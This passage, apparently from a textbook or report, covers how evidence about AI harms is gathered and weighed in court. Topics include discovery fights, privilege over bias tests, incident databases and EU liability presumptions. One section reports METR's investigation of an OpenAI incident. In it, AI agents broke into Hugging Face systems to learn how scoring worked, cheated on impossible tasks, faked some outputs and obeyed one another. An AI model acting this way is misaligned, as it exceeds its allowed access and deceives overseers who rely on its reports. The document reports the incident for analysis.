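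Each side had counted messages in the same log. Neither count shows what effect the messages had, since one reply at a bad moment may matter more than a hundred others. The log contains only what Adam typed, so to learn about his health, family and school, investigators also need medical records and interviews with people who knew him. Even with that evidence, they cannot observe what he would have done without the chatbot.

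Under California law, a jury has to decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The chatbot need not have been the only cause, so earlier suicidal thoughts are not a complete defence. But conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. An expert could replay parts of the conversation on several versions of ChatGPT to find out whether a design choice made harmful replies more common. This would be evidence about the product's design, but not about how a safer reply would have affected Adam.

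### Florida's case against OpenAI

A state can sue without representing a particular injured person. On June 1, 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive and unfair trade practices and for creating a public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted. It also alleges that Altman himself chose which features to release, and it seeks to hold him personally liable.

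The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", a standard phrase for claims that a party believes but has not yet proved.

The deception claim depends partly on those public statements. Florida quotes advertisements that present ChatGPT as a help with health care, farming and family businesses, and objects that they do so without mentioning it can be wrong. To prove deception, the state can compare the advertising with the product and doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so this claim is easier to prove than the Raines' claim. The nuisance claim requires evidence that ChatGPT endangers the public, which again raises the difficult questions about causation.

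Some of Florida's evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable is weaker than it looks. The state cites a study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45 percent of answers about world events. That figure combines several chatbots, and it does not cover tasks like the recipes and spreadsheets in the advertisements. Florida also quotes wild claims from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. These seem to be the conversations that the *Washington Post* analysed in 2025, which users had chosen to share by creating public links. The sample therefore probably contains a higher share of strange replies than ChatGPT conversations in general.

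### Six days at OpenAI's offices

Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, two from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had direct access to records that an outside claimant would struggle to get, but they worked on terms agreed with OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in detail.

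OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. They worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. To check the new set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI supplied.

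This was enough to test at least one rival explanation. Based on press reports, the attorneys general had written that the intrusion was meant to steal a test's answer key. The researchers found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scoring worked.

The researchers could not go much further into causes. The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed. The researchers found that it had, because many of its tasks were impossible, which drove the agents to look for ways to cheat. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed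 one another, but the agreement did not cover investigating this.

The agreement also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its response. A court would need evidence on both to decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, so the report is much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether anyone breached a duty.

The researchers could not query the main model, which made up about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it made rerunning the incident impossible, so nobody outside OpenAI could measure how often the model would behave this way or whether it would have stopped if given different instructions.

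The records were also imperfect. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained outputs that the agents had deliberately faked. The researchers saw only small, obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out better-hidden ones. They had too little time to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the break-in, to analyse them. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

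OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction choices. The Royal Commission in Australia did not have this concern because it could investigate without an invitation.

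For a full investigation, METR wants to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Complaints and incident databases

Most incidents are never investigated in this way. Some are recorded only in a complaint to the company or a regulator, or in a collection such as the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports. These sources are useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days, after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything.

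Complaints can also lead a lawyer to other people with the same injury. A dated complaint, like a dated staff report, can show that the company had notice of the alleged fault. But complaints are usually unverified, and several may describe the same event.

Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how much a system is used as well as how many harms it causes. Suppose a database has 40 reports about one chatbot, which has 100 million users, and 10 about another, which has 5 million. The first has 0.4 reports per million users and the second has 2, so the chatbot with fewer reports has the higher rate. These rates include only reported harms. If one in ten injured users of the first chatbot complains, but only one in 100 of the second, the true rates of injury are 4 and 200 per million users.

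Drug regulators face the same problem with reports of side effects. One way they handle it is to compare how often a particular side effect appears among the reports for different drugs. Complaints about chatbots can be compared in the same way. If 30 of 200 complaints about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 5 of 200 about a rival, the difference is a reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how many people use either product. But a widely reported lawsuit can prompt many people to describe their experience in the same terms, so the difference doesn't prove that the chatbot causes more delusions.

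Companies can count all uses of their AI systems. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure does not measure how many people were injured, but no outsider could have calculated it from complaints.

Mandatory reporting can fill some of the gaps, but only for incidents that fit the legal definition. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an evaluation.

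## How claimants, regulators and researchers obtain evidence that companies hold

METR could examine the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI invited it. A court, however, can compel a company to hand over evidence. In the United States this mostly happens in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and data from the other. To reach discovery, a claimant must first file a complaint that states enough facts to make her claim plausible. Each request she then makes must be relevant to the claim and proportionate to the needs of the case.

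Suppose the 58-year-old applicant sues the vendor of the résumé screener. She needs the vendor's records to prove that her graduation date lowered her score. The vendor refuses to open them because, it says, she has given no reason to think the date did so. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" and find it in disputes over DNA software, visas and copyright. The companies and agencies they studied argued either that the other side did not need the evidence, or that producing it would expose trade secrets, compromise users' privacy or take too much staff time. Many such cases end before a court considers who is right.

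An outside audit can supply the evidence a claimant needs to request more evidence from a company. The paired test of the screener gives the applicant a specific reason to ask for her score and for the version of the program that produced it.

### Two rulings on the same DNA software

TrueAllele, like STRmix, calculates how strongly a DNA mixture points to a suspect. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a defendant wanted the program's source code to challenge the prosecution's expert evidence. The California Court of Appeal refused, reasoning that his own expert already understood the method from patents and published articles, and that peer-reviewed studies had tested the program. Much of the evidence for these points came from Mark Perlin, who had developed TrueAllele, had a financial interest in it and was testifying for the prosecution.

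In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code. The defence could point to FST, a program based on a similar method. A review of FST's code had found that it left out some of the DNA data. This omission, which nobody could have learned of from the published description, turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The court also noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele, and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement.

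The New Jersey court had the better argument. Many programs can fit one description of a method, and an error may lie in a detail that the description omits. The FST review showed that such faults exist and that experts need the code to find them, although it did not show that TrueAllele had the same fault. Later claimants can use this argument only if someone has already examined a similar program's code. Both cases were also criminal prosecutions, and a rejected job applicant has a weaker claim on a company's secrets than a defendant who may go to prison.

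In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it enough that Eric Loomis could see his COMPAS scores, check the answers and criminal record used to produce them, and read earlier studies of the program's accuracy. He could have corrected a wrong conviction date, but he could not find out how much weight the program gave to each answer or whether it was accurate for people like him. The court recognised part of the problem and required a written warning to judges that the program was proprietary, that its scores were based on data about groups, and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population. Judges therefore learn about weaknesses that defendants have no means of investigating.

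Organisations can also resist a request by arguing that the program is irrelevant because a person made the decision. In the Canadian visa case *Mehrara v. Canada*, the applicant did not obtain the officers' working notes or information about a separate risk indicator, and officials had been deleting the Chinook spreadsheets every day. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care elderly patients need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth has similarly argued that the program only guided physicians. But UnitedHealth had promised in its policies that physicians would make the decisions, so the claim for breach of contract could go ahead. The choice of legal claim can therefore determine whether a program's role counts as relevant.

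### Seven advantages and a three-part test

Cen and colleagues list seven things that companies usually have and claimants lack. Four are sources of evidence: the model, its training and test data, the documents that record design decisions, and the logs of how people used the model. The other three are expertise, computing power and infrastructure such as testing software, which help make sense of that evidence.

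Even after a company agrees to share its data, the evidence claimants can get depends on how they are able to search it. In *New York Times v. Microsoft*, newspapers suing over copyright wanted to search OpenAI's training data for their articles. OpenAI gave their lawyers two virtual machines for the search. The newspapers spent more than 150 hours on it, then lost the programs and results stored on one of the machines. Each side blamed the other for the loss. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny almost 500 million statements about individual articles, and OpenAI objected that this was unreasonable. The parties ended up with a search for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. OpenAI can run this search itself, but the search will miss paraphrases.

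One form of access can often replace another. An applicant who can run experiments on a model may not need its source code, and a vendor may prefer to allow the experiments. Cen and colleagues build this into a test for judges:

1. The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her claim, or if she could not prove it even with everything the company has.
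2. The judge compares the benefit of the requested access with its risk. The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to obtain equivalent access herself, and the risk is the company's expected financial loss. This ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to "reproduce the cause of action", roughly the least that would let her make out her claim.
3. The company can propose an alternative, such as supervised testing, if it is just as useful for proving the claim and its ratio of benefit to risk is no lower.

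For the résumé applicant, the minimum might be her log entry and permission to rescore her résumé with a later graduation date. Suppose imitating this access would cost her $200,000, and granting it carries a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret worth $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. The ratio of her cost to the expected loss is 20. If she asks for the whole model and its training data, imitating that access might cost $5 million and the expected loss might be $1 million. That ratio is only 5, so her request fails.

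But if the model would cost $20 million to recreate, the ratio is again 20 and the request passes, even though the vendor's expected loss is a hundred times what it would be under the minimum. The second step therefore does not limit how much a claimant can demand. The third step would limit it in this example, because the vendor could offer to rescore her résumé instead.

A court would struggle to estimate the numbers in any case. A log entry from last March cannot be recreated, so its benefit has no sensible monetary value. The definition of risk also does not say whether to count the risk of losing the lawsuit. If that risk counts, the evidence most damaging to the company becomes the hardest to obtain. Part of the original problem also returns, because a judge needs some idea of what is in the company's files to identify the minimum access or decide whether the files would prove the claim.

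The first and third steps are more practical. Judges already ask whether a claimant needs the evidence and whether something less intrusive would do. They can also order a sample to estimate the value of evidence before ordering all of it. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment discrimination case, the company had old emails on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court had it restore a sample first, reviewed the results, and then allowed further restoration with the employee paying part of the cost. A judge could similarly order a vendor to rescore 200 applications with its model, and go further only if the results suggested a problem.

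### The discovery order in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer rejected him. He and the other plaintiffs say that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Each employer decides whether to switch the tools on, and applicants usually can't tell which employers have. In July 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that use its HiredScore features, according to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025).

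The plaintiffs also requested Workday's own tests for bias, its customers' data on applicants and some of its reports to the federal government. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ordered Workday to produce only the reports, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

Beeler accepted that the bias tests had some value as evidence, but held that attorney-client privilege protected the data, the code and the results. Privilege normally covers communications between a client and a lawyer, not the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that code written by data scientists is not a communication with a lawyer. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Beeler relied on a 2004 case, *Suboh v. BellSouth*, which distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choice of what to compile and how to analyse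 it, since that choice can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Workday had stated that its lawyers selected the test data, that the purpose of the tests was legal advice, and that it had not sent the results to any regulator. Workday had also told the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that it did not give up the privilege by mentioning the tests outside court.

Beeler found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' data. A party has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and Beeler took control to mean a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Workday stored the data, but under its contracts the customers owned it and could go to court to stop Workday from disclosing it. The plaintiffs can subpoena the data from the customers, but some of them had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides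 to work out a solution.

Workday did have to hand over the reports on the makeup of its workforce that it had submitted to the EEOC, and its filings with the office that monitors federal contractors. Beeler considered these documents relevant to whether Workday knew of possible disparities, because the company uses the same tools to hire its own staff. They are a poor substitute for customers' data, since workforce reports leave out rejected applicants and Workday is only one of more than 11,500 organisations that use its software.

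On June 24, 2026, Judge Lin left the decision in place, calling it "well-reasoned". The decision does not bind other courts, and a company whose lawyers were less involved could lose. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts it with a ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, where a party claimed privilege over a spreadsheet of prompts and AI outputs. That court decided that the spreadsheet was a business document despite lawyers' apparent involvement in making it.

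The missing data have since become part of Workday's defence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not include it. Workday may be describing the evidence fairly, but these gaps do not show that its tools treat older people equally.

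Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. That comparison shows very little, because most applications fail at any employer and people who join a lawsuit over rejections have been rejected. An auditor would want to compare how far older applicants' advancement rate fell below younger applicants' in each group of employers, which requires data the plaintiffs lack. Judge Lin is due to hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

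### Should a company's bias tests be secret?

The argument for privilege is that companies will test more honestly if the results cannot be used against them. A vendor that expects its findings to be used in court may run only the tests it is confident of passing, or none at all. With privilege, its lawyers can ask for the most demanding tests and tell the engineers to fix any problems they find. Applicants would then benefit from a fairer program even if they never saw the results. The Supreme Court similarly justified the privilege in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) as a way to encourage frank communication between companies and their lawyers.

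But the tests may be the best evidence available, because a vendor can test its program on far more applications than an outsider can. Under Beeler's reasoning, even a report proving that the vendor knew of the age penalty before the sale could remain secret if lawyers had curated the test. The vendor could still advertise that it checks for bias. Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers and their vendors, describes the ruling as a roadmap and advises companies to set up privileged testing "from day one".

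Nobody seems to have measured whether privilege leads to more testing. Vendors have other reasons to test, including customer requests and laws such as New York City's, and companies may lose privilege over tests they carry out to satisfy a regulator. A company also risks having to produce its secret test results if it argues in court that they show no bias.

Privilege would hinder claimants less if they could repeat the tests. Beeler protected the lawyers' selection and analysis but not every fact about every applicant, so an expert with the customers' raw data could run her own analysis. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs got neither the tests nor the raw data from Workday. A reasonable rule would let a company keep its lawyers' tests secret only if the other side can get the data to run its own. Employers could help by changing their contracts with vendors. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation*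 (2026) recommends that they negotiate rights to their own applicant and scoring data and to the results of any bias testing. An employer with those rights could no longer tell a claimant to get the evidence from the vendor.

### Regulators and researchers

A regulator can question a company without first having to survive a motion to dismiss. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency can investigate merely because it suspects a violation of the law, or even because it wants assurance that there is none. The Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to answer questions for a general study. In September 2025, it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children.

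An agency investigating a résumé screener could demand scores from the vendor and hiring records from the employers. But it must first choose to investigate, and the EEOC has been closing the type of case where such records would be most useful. The evidence also may not reach the people affected, because Title VII makes it a crime for EEOC staff to publish what they learn in an investigation before a lawsuit begins.

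The European Commission has broader powers over the largest online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, it can demand information, inspect premises, and order access to databases and algorithms. A platform that supplies incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to 1 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover. In January 2025, the Commission told X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system and to preserve records of future changes to it.

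Article 40 of the Act extends access to researchers, who can ask a platform directly for data that anyone can see on it, such as public posts. For confidential data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. Their project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to minors, elections and mental health. The platform then has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative. The detailed rules for confidential data took effect only in October 2025.

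This avoids much of the circular problem, because a researcher has to show that a risk is worth studying, not that the platform has injured anyone. She could ask for the results of a platform's experiments on teenagers, which outside scientists have so far seen only with the company's permission. But she can use confidential data only for research on systemic risks, so she could not collect evidence about one child for a parent. She must publish her results, though, and the parent's lawyer could cite them. Article 40 covers only the largest platforms and search engines, so it does not help researchers study résumé screeners.

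The Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for restricting researchers' access to public data. It found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting this data themselves, including by automated means, and that its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. In October, the Commission had reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were also making public data too difficult to access. The fine on X also covered other breaches, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for refusing researchers access. It came two years after the investigation began, which is too long for a researcher studying an election to wait.

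### How often claimants win with and without evidence

Stewart's collection of 168 legal cases offers a rough measure of how much access to evidence matters. By the time of the study, 120 had ended. Claimants or regulators succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases (93 percent) in which they had some access to evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 (9 percent) in which they had none. In that case, California reversed mass lockouts from a state benefits system after a public outcry, not because anyone had proved a fault.

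This large gap does not show that access to records causes claims to succeed. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the data. Claimants who obtain the records and find nothing may drop the case, which removes failures from the group with access. Judges may also be more willing to order discovery when a claim already looks strong, and strong claims tend to win anyway. Stewart acknowledges these limitations and presents the figures as evidence of where claims fail.

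The way the study gathered its cases probably widened the gap further. Some came from regulators' published consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings against companies. Nearly all of these count as successes under the study's definition, and regulators can usually compel evidence. Government agencies had access in every resolved case they brought, so the study has no data on how they fare without it. A fairer comparison, though a small one, is among private lawyers and people representing themselves, where 17 of 23 succeeded with access and one of nine without.

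Stewart alone classified every case, then reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and gave 94 percent the same rating for access. This shows that Stewart's judgements were consistent, but another person might have rated the cases differently. The definition of access is a more serious problem. A claimant who could make a specific, testable allegation, such as that a system penalised people over 50, could count as having partial access, while one who alleged only general bias counted as having none. A precise complaint may reflect a good lawyer with a good case, which also makes success more likely, so the definition may explain part of the link between access and success.

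The group without access also has very few resolved cases, 11 in one table of the study and 13 in another. Another 17 cases without access were still in progress, compared with 31 with access. If all 17 succeeded and all 31 failed, the success rates would be 64 percent without access and 72 percent with it. That outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on unfinished cases.

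Stewart's practical proposal does not depend on these percentages. A rejected applicant could ask, within 30 days of a decision, to run up to 50 altered versions of her application through the version of the program that judged it. She could do this without a lawyer, a lawsuit or the source code. If the 58-year-old's résumé passed with a later graduation date, the employer would have to justify the difference.

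European law already entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision, but not to a way of checking whether the explanation is true. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much to pass on to her. In Stewart's collection, four claimants received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

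A company could give applicants or auditors a fairer program to test than the one it uses. To prevent this, Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for companies that switch programs. Companies would also have to keep records for three years and preserve old versions of their programs. Based on what companies spend on credit disputes and requests for personal data, Stewart estimates that testing would add only a few percent to the cost of running a system. This estimate may be too low for a vendor that updates a large model every few weeks and has to keep every version ready to run.

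## Admissibility, burden of proof and legal presumptions

Suppose the 58-year-old applicant now has an independent auditor's paired test of the résumé screener. Her lawyer faces three questions: whether the court may consider the test, whether it proves enough, and who loses if the court is still unsure at the end.

Even a sound test may leave the judge unsure whether the date changed this applicant's result. If the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, the applicant loses, because claimants normally bear the burden of proof. A legislature can change this with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it.

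### The paired test as expert evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the court, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to check the reliability of scientific evidence before a jury hears it. They can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has passed peer review, its error rate, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. These factors are guidelines, so an expert can fall short on one and still testify. The evidence must also fit the dispute.

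The paired test does well on testability because it could have shown that graduation dates make no difference. But its result is convincing only if the auditor chose the hypothesis beforehand. If she tries 20 irrelevant traits with a 5 percent rate of false alarms for each, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Before starting, the auditor should give an outsider a dated plan that names the trait, the measure, the number of pairs and the result that would count as a disparity. She should also keep records of the tests that found nothing. The vendor may learn of those tests anyway, because an expert hired to testify in federal court generally has to disclose the facts and data she considered.

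The 5 percent figure accounts for chance but not for mistakes such as a script that mixes up two files. To measure the error rate of the whole procedure, the auditor can run it on a program known to ignore dates and on a copy with a deliberate age penalty. If the procedure reports a disparity in 4 of 100 runs on the first program and 97 of 100 on the second, she can tell the court that it raises a false alarm about 4 percent of the time and misses a penalty of that size about 3 percent of the time.

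Peer review and acceptance are also fairly easy to show, since economists have published studies with matched applications for decades. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss et al., 2023) warns that disputes over how to evaluate algorithms could lead courts to exclude expert evidence. This risk seems greater for an expert who calls a system "unfair", as the argument over COMPAS showed, than for one who says only that changing a date lowered a score.

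No single standard governs paired tests of AI, so the auditor should write down her own protocol, including where the résumés came from, how she sampled them and why she excluded any. She should also keep the code that submitted the résumés and calculated the results, so that the vendor's expert can repeat the work.

Fit is the hardest requirement to meet. The auditor may have tested a different version from the one that rejected the applicant, and a test on software engineers' résumés may not apply to a nurse. If the vendor doesn't disclose version numbers, the auditor can submit the same 50 résumés at the start and end of the test. If each version always gives the same résumé the same score, any change in the scores means the program was updated during the test. Connecting the test to an earlier decision still requires the vendor's log.

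An auditor who published her findings before anyone sued has an advantage. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges gave weight to whether experts had done their research independently of the litigation.

### From a file on a laptop to an exhibit

A lawyer usually can't give the jury a published audit as proof that its findings are true. Used that way, the audit is hearsay, a statement made outside court, so unless an exception applies, the auditor has to testify and face cross-examination.

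The lawyer must also authenticate the records, which means giving enough evidence that they are what she says they are. One method, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe a process and show that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on federal rulings from 2020 to April 2026, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. The two differ because a file can be a genuine record of a program's output even when that output is wrong.

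The auditor should keep the raw outputs exactly as she received them, as well as her spreadsheet of results. On the day of the test, she can calculate a hash of each file and send the hashes to an outsider. She also needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the files, where, and who could change them. These records help show that nobody altered the results later, but they don't show that the test was well designed.

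When auditors use AI to analyse their results, the analysis may itself be unreliable. An expert who relies on it has to defend it under Rule 702. But if a party offers a program's output without an expert, Rule 702 doesn't obviously apply, according to 2025 papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules. A proposed Rule 707 would subject such output to the same reliability requirements. The Committee put the proposal out for public comment after studying AI evidence for three years (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). In May 2026 it recommended no action for the time being, revised the text and planned further study (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

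For now, an auditor who uses a language model to sort 10,000 chatbot replies into harmful and harmless should record the prompts and the model's version, and check a random sample by hand. She can then report the model's error rate before opposing counsel asks for it. If she disagrees with the model on 12 of 300 replies, the error rate is about 4 percent.

### Injuries that federal courts recognise

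A federal court will not decide a case, however good the evidence, unless the claimant has standing. Metcalf and colleagues explain that standing requires an injury, a link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a remedy that the court can order. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the injury must be concrete, particular to the claimant, and actual or imminent. Later cases have held that fear of future harm, or a breach of procedure with no further consequence, is generally not enough.

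In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to businesses could claim damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 had the same kind of error in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it during the period in question. An audit of the files would have found all the errors, but to show which people could sue, the auditor would also have needed the records of who had received each report.

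Some failures also harm people in ways the law does not recognise. Metcalf and colleagues describe how German journalists tested software that assessed job candidates from videos. Adding a bookcase to the background significantly changed a candidate's scores. Arbitrary scoring is not in itself unlawful discrimination in the United States, even though a rejected candidate could reasonably find it absurd.

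In *Newman v. Google*, Black video creators claimed that YouTube had restricted their videos because of their race. Part of their evidence was that Google had dismissed the AI researcher Timnit Gebru after she complained about biased tools. The court rejected this evidence. Even if Gebru was right, her complaint could not replace a test of the system that had restricted the creators' videos.

Disparate impact claims under Title VII don't require proof of intent, so Metcalf and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a rejected job applicant would have to prove intentional discrimination. They are right, however, that publishing an audit doesn't give anyone a right to act on it. They propose laws that would let the public go to court to challenge companies' assessments of their own systems. Even under such laws, a federal court might turn away someone who complained only of a missing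 or careless assessment, for lack of standing. A claimant who had also lost a job or a benefit would be in a much stronger position, and state courts can apply their own rules on standing.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the new EU law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives people injured by defective products more help with evidence. It covers software, including AI used over the internet, and claimants do not have to prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. The previous law still covers older products, but an older product that is substantially updated counts as new.

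Suppose a company launches a companion chatbot in Germany in January 2027. A 17-year-old uses it for two months, and it repeatedly praises her for skipping meals. She then needs hospital treatment for an eating disorder, and her family sues.

The family first has to show a type of damage that the Directive covers. A medically recognised injury to psychological health qualifies, so a diagnosed eating disorder should, but unhappiness alone would not. The company may object that it is not liable for words, since the European Union states in the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, that information is not a product. The family can answer that it is suing over an AI system that behaved dangerously, not over the content of a book. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

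Under Article 9, the family can get evidence from the company once they have presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The family has the chat log and the medical records. They may also have an outside audit in which test accounts posing as 17-year-olds mentioned skipping meals, and the chatbot praised them in 60 of 500 conversations. They could then ask for the company's safety tests and version history. The court can order the company to compile new documents and explain technical material clearly. But it must respect legal privilege and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict who sees trade secrets. The company can also request relevant evidence from the family.

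Article 10 leaves the burden of proving defect, damage and causation with the claimant, but it makes the court presume a defect in three situations:

1. The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
2. The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
3. The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

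If the company hands over everything it has, the family can't use the first presumption, even if the files contain no useful tests. Records the company deleted long ago are no longer at its disposal, so their absence might not trigger this presumption either. A missing log can trigger the second presumption, but only if a law required the product to keep it.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log their operation, but the EU has postponed many of the duties for these systems until late 2027 or later. Claimants cannot obtain a presumption by showing that a company breached a duty that does not yet apply. The delay may not matter much for the chatbot, because companion chatbots are generally not on the Act's high-risk list. The family could instead rely on the Act's ban on AI that exploits age-related vulnerabilities, which has applied since February 2025. They would have to show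 that the chatbot met the ban's strict conditions and that the ban counts as a product safety rule.

It also seems doubtful that the family could show an obvious malfunction. The Directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A reply praising someone for skipping meals is fluent and looks ordinary, and the company would say that the program was working. The family would also have to prove that the malfunction caused the illness, which is the harder part of their case.

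If no presumption applies, the family has to prove that the chatbot lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, taking into account the needs of its intended users. The audit can help the family prove this. A warning on the screen would not excuse an otherwise defective product. A comparison with a safer chatbot would help to show what is possible, but the existence of a better product is not enough to prove a defect.

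The court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the family has established the defect and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. According to the recitals, courts should judge this mainly from similar cases. Eating disorders have many causes and case reports about chatbots are recent, so the company would contest this too.

The remaining presumption, in Article 10(4), seems designed for cases like this. It applies if, despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, causation or both, and shows that whatever she cannot prove is at least likely. The recitals list machine learning as an example of technical complexity. The family has to argue that the difficulty exists but doesn't have to explain how the model works.

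The Directive sets no numerical threshold for "likely". In Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, requiring only likelihood could substantially ease the claimant's burden. In Ireland, a civil claimant already wins by showing that her case is more likely true than not, so the presumption adds little if "likely" means more than 50 percent. A population study with a relative risk of 1.5 would not meet that threshold by itself, because the simple formula (1.5 − 1)/1.5 gives a 33 percent chance of causation.

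The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It might produce school medical records showing that the illness began before she used the chatbot, or logs showing that the worst replies came after her admission to hospital. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. That would be very hard to believe if an outside auditor had found the defect with 500 test conversations. The company cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arrived in a later update if it controlled that update.

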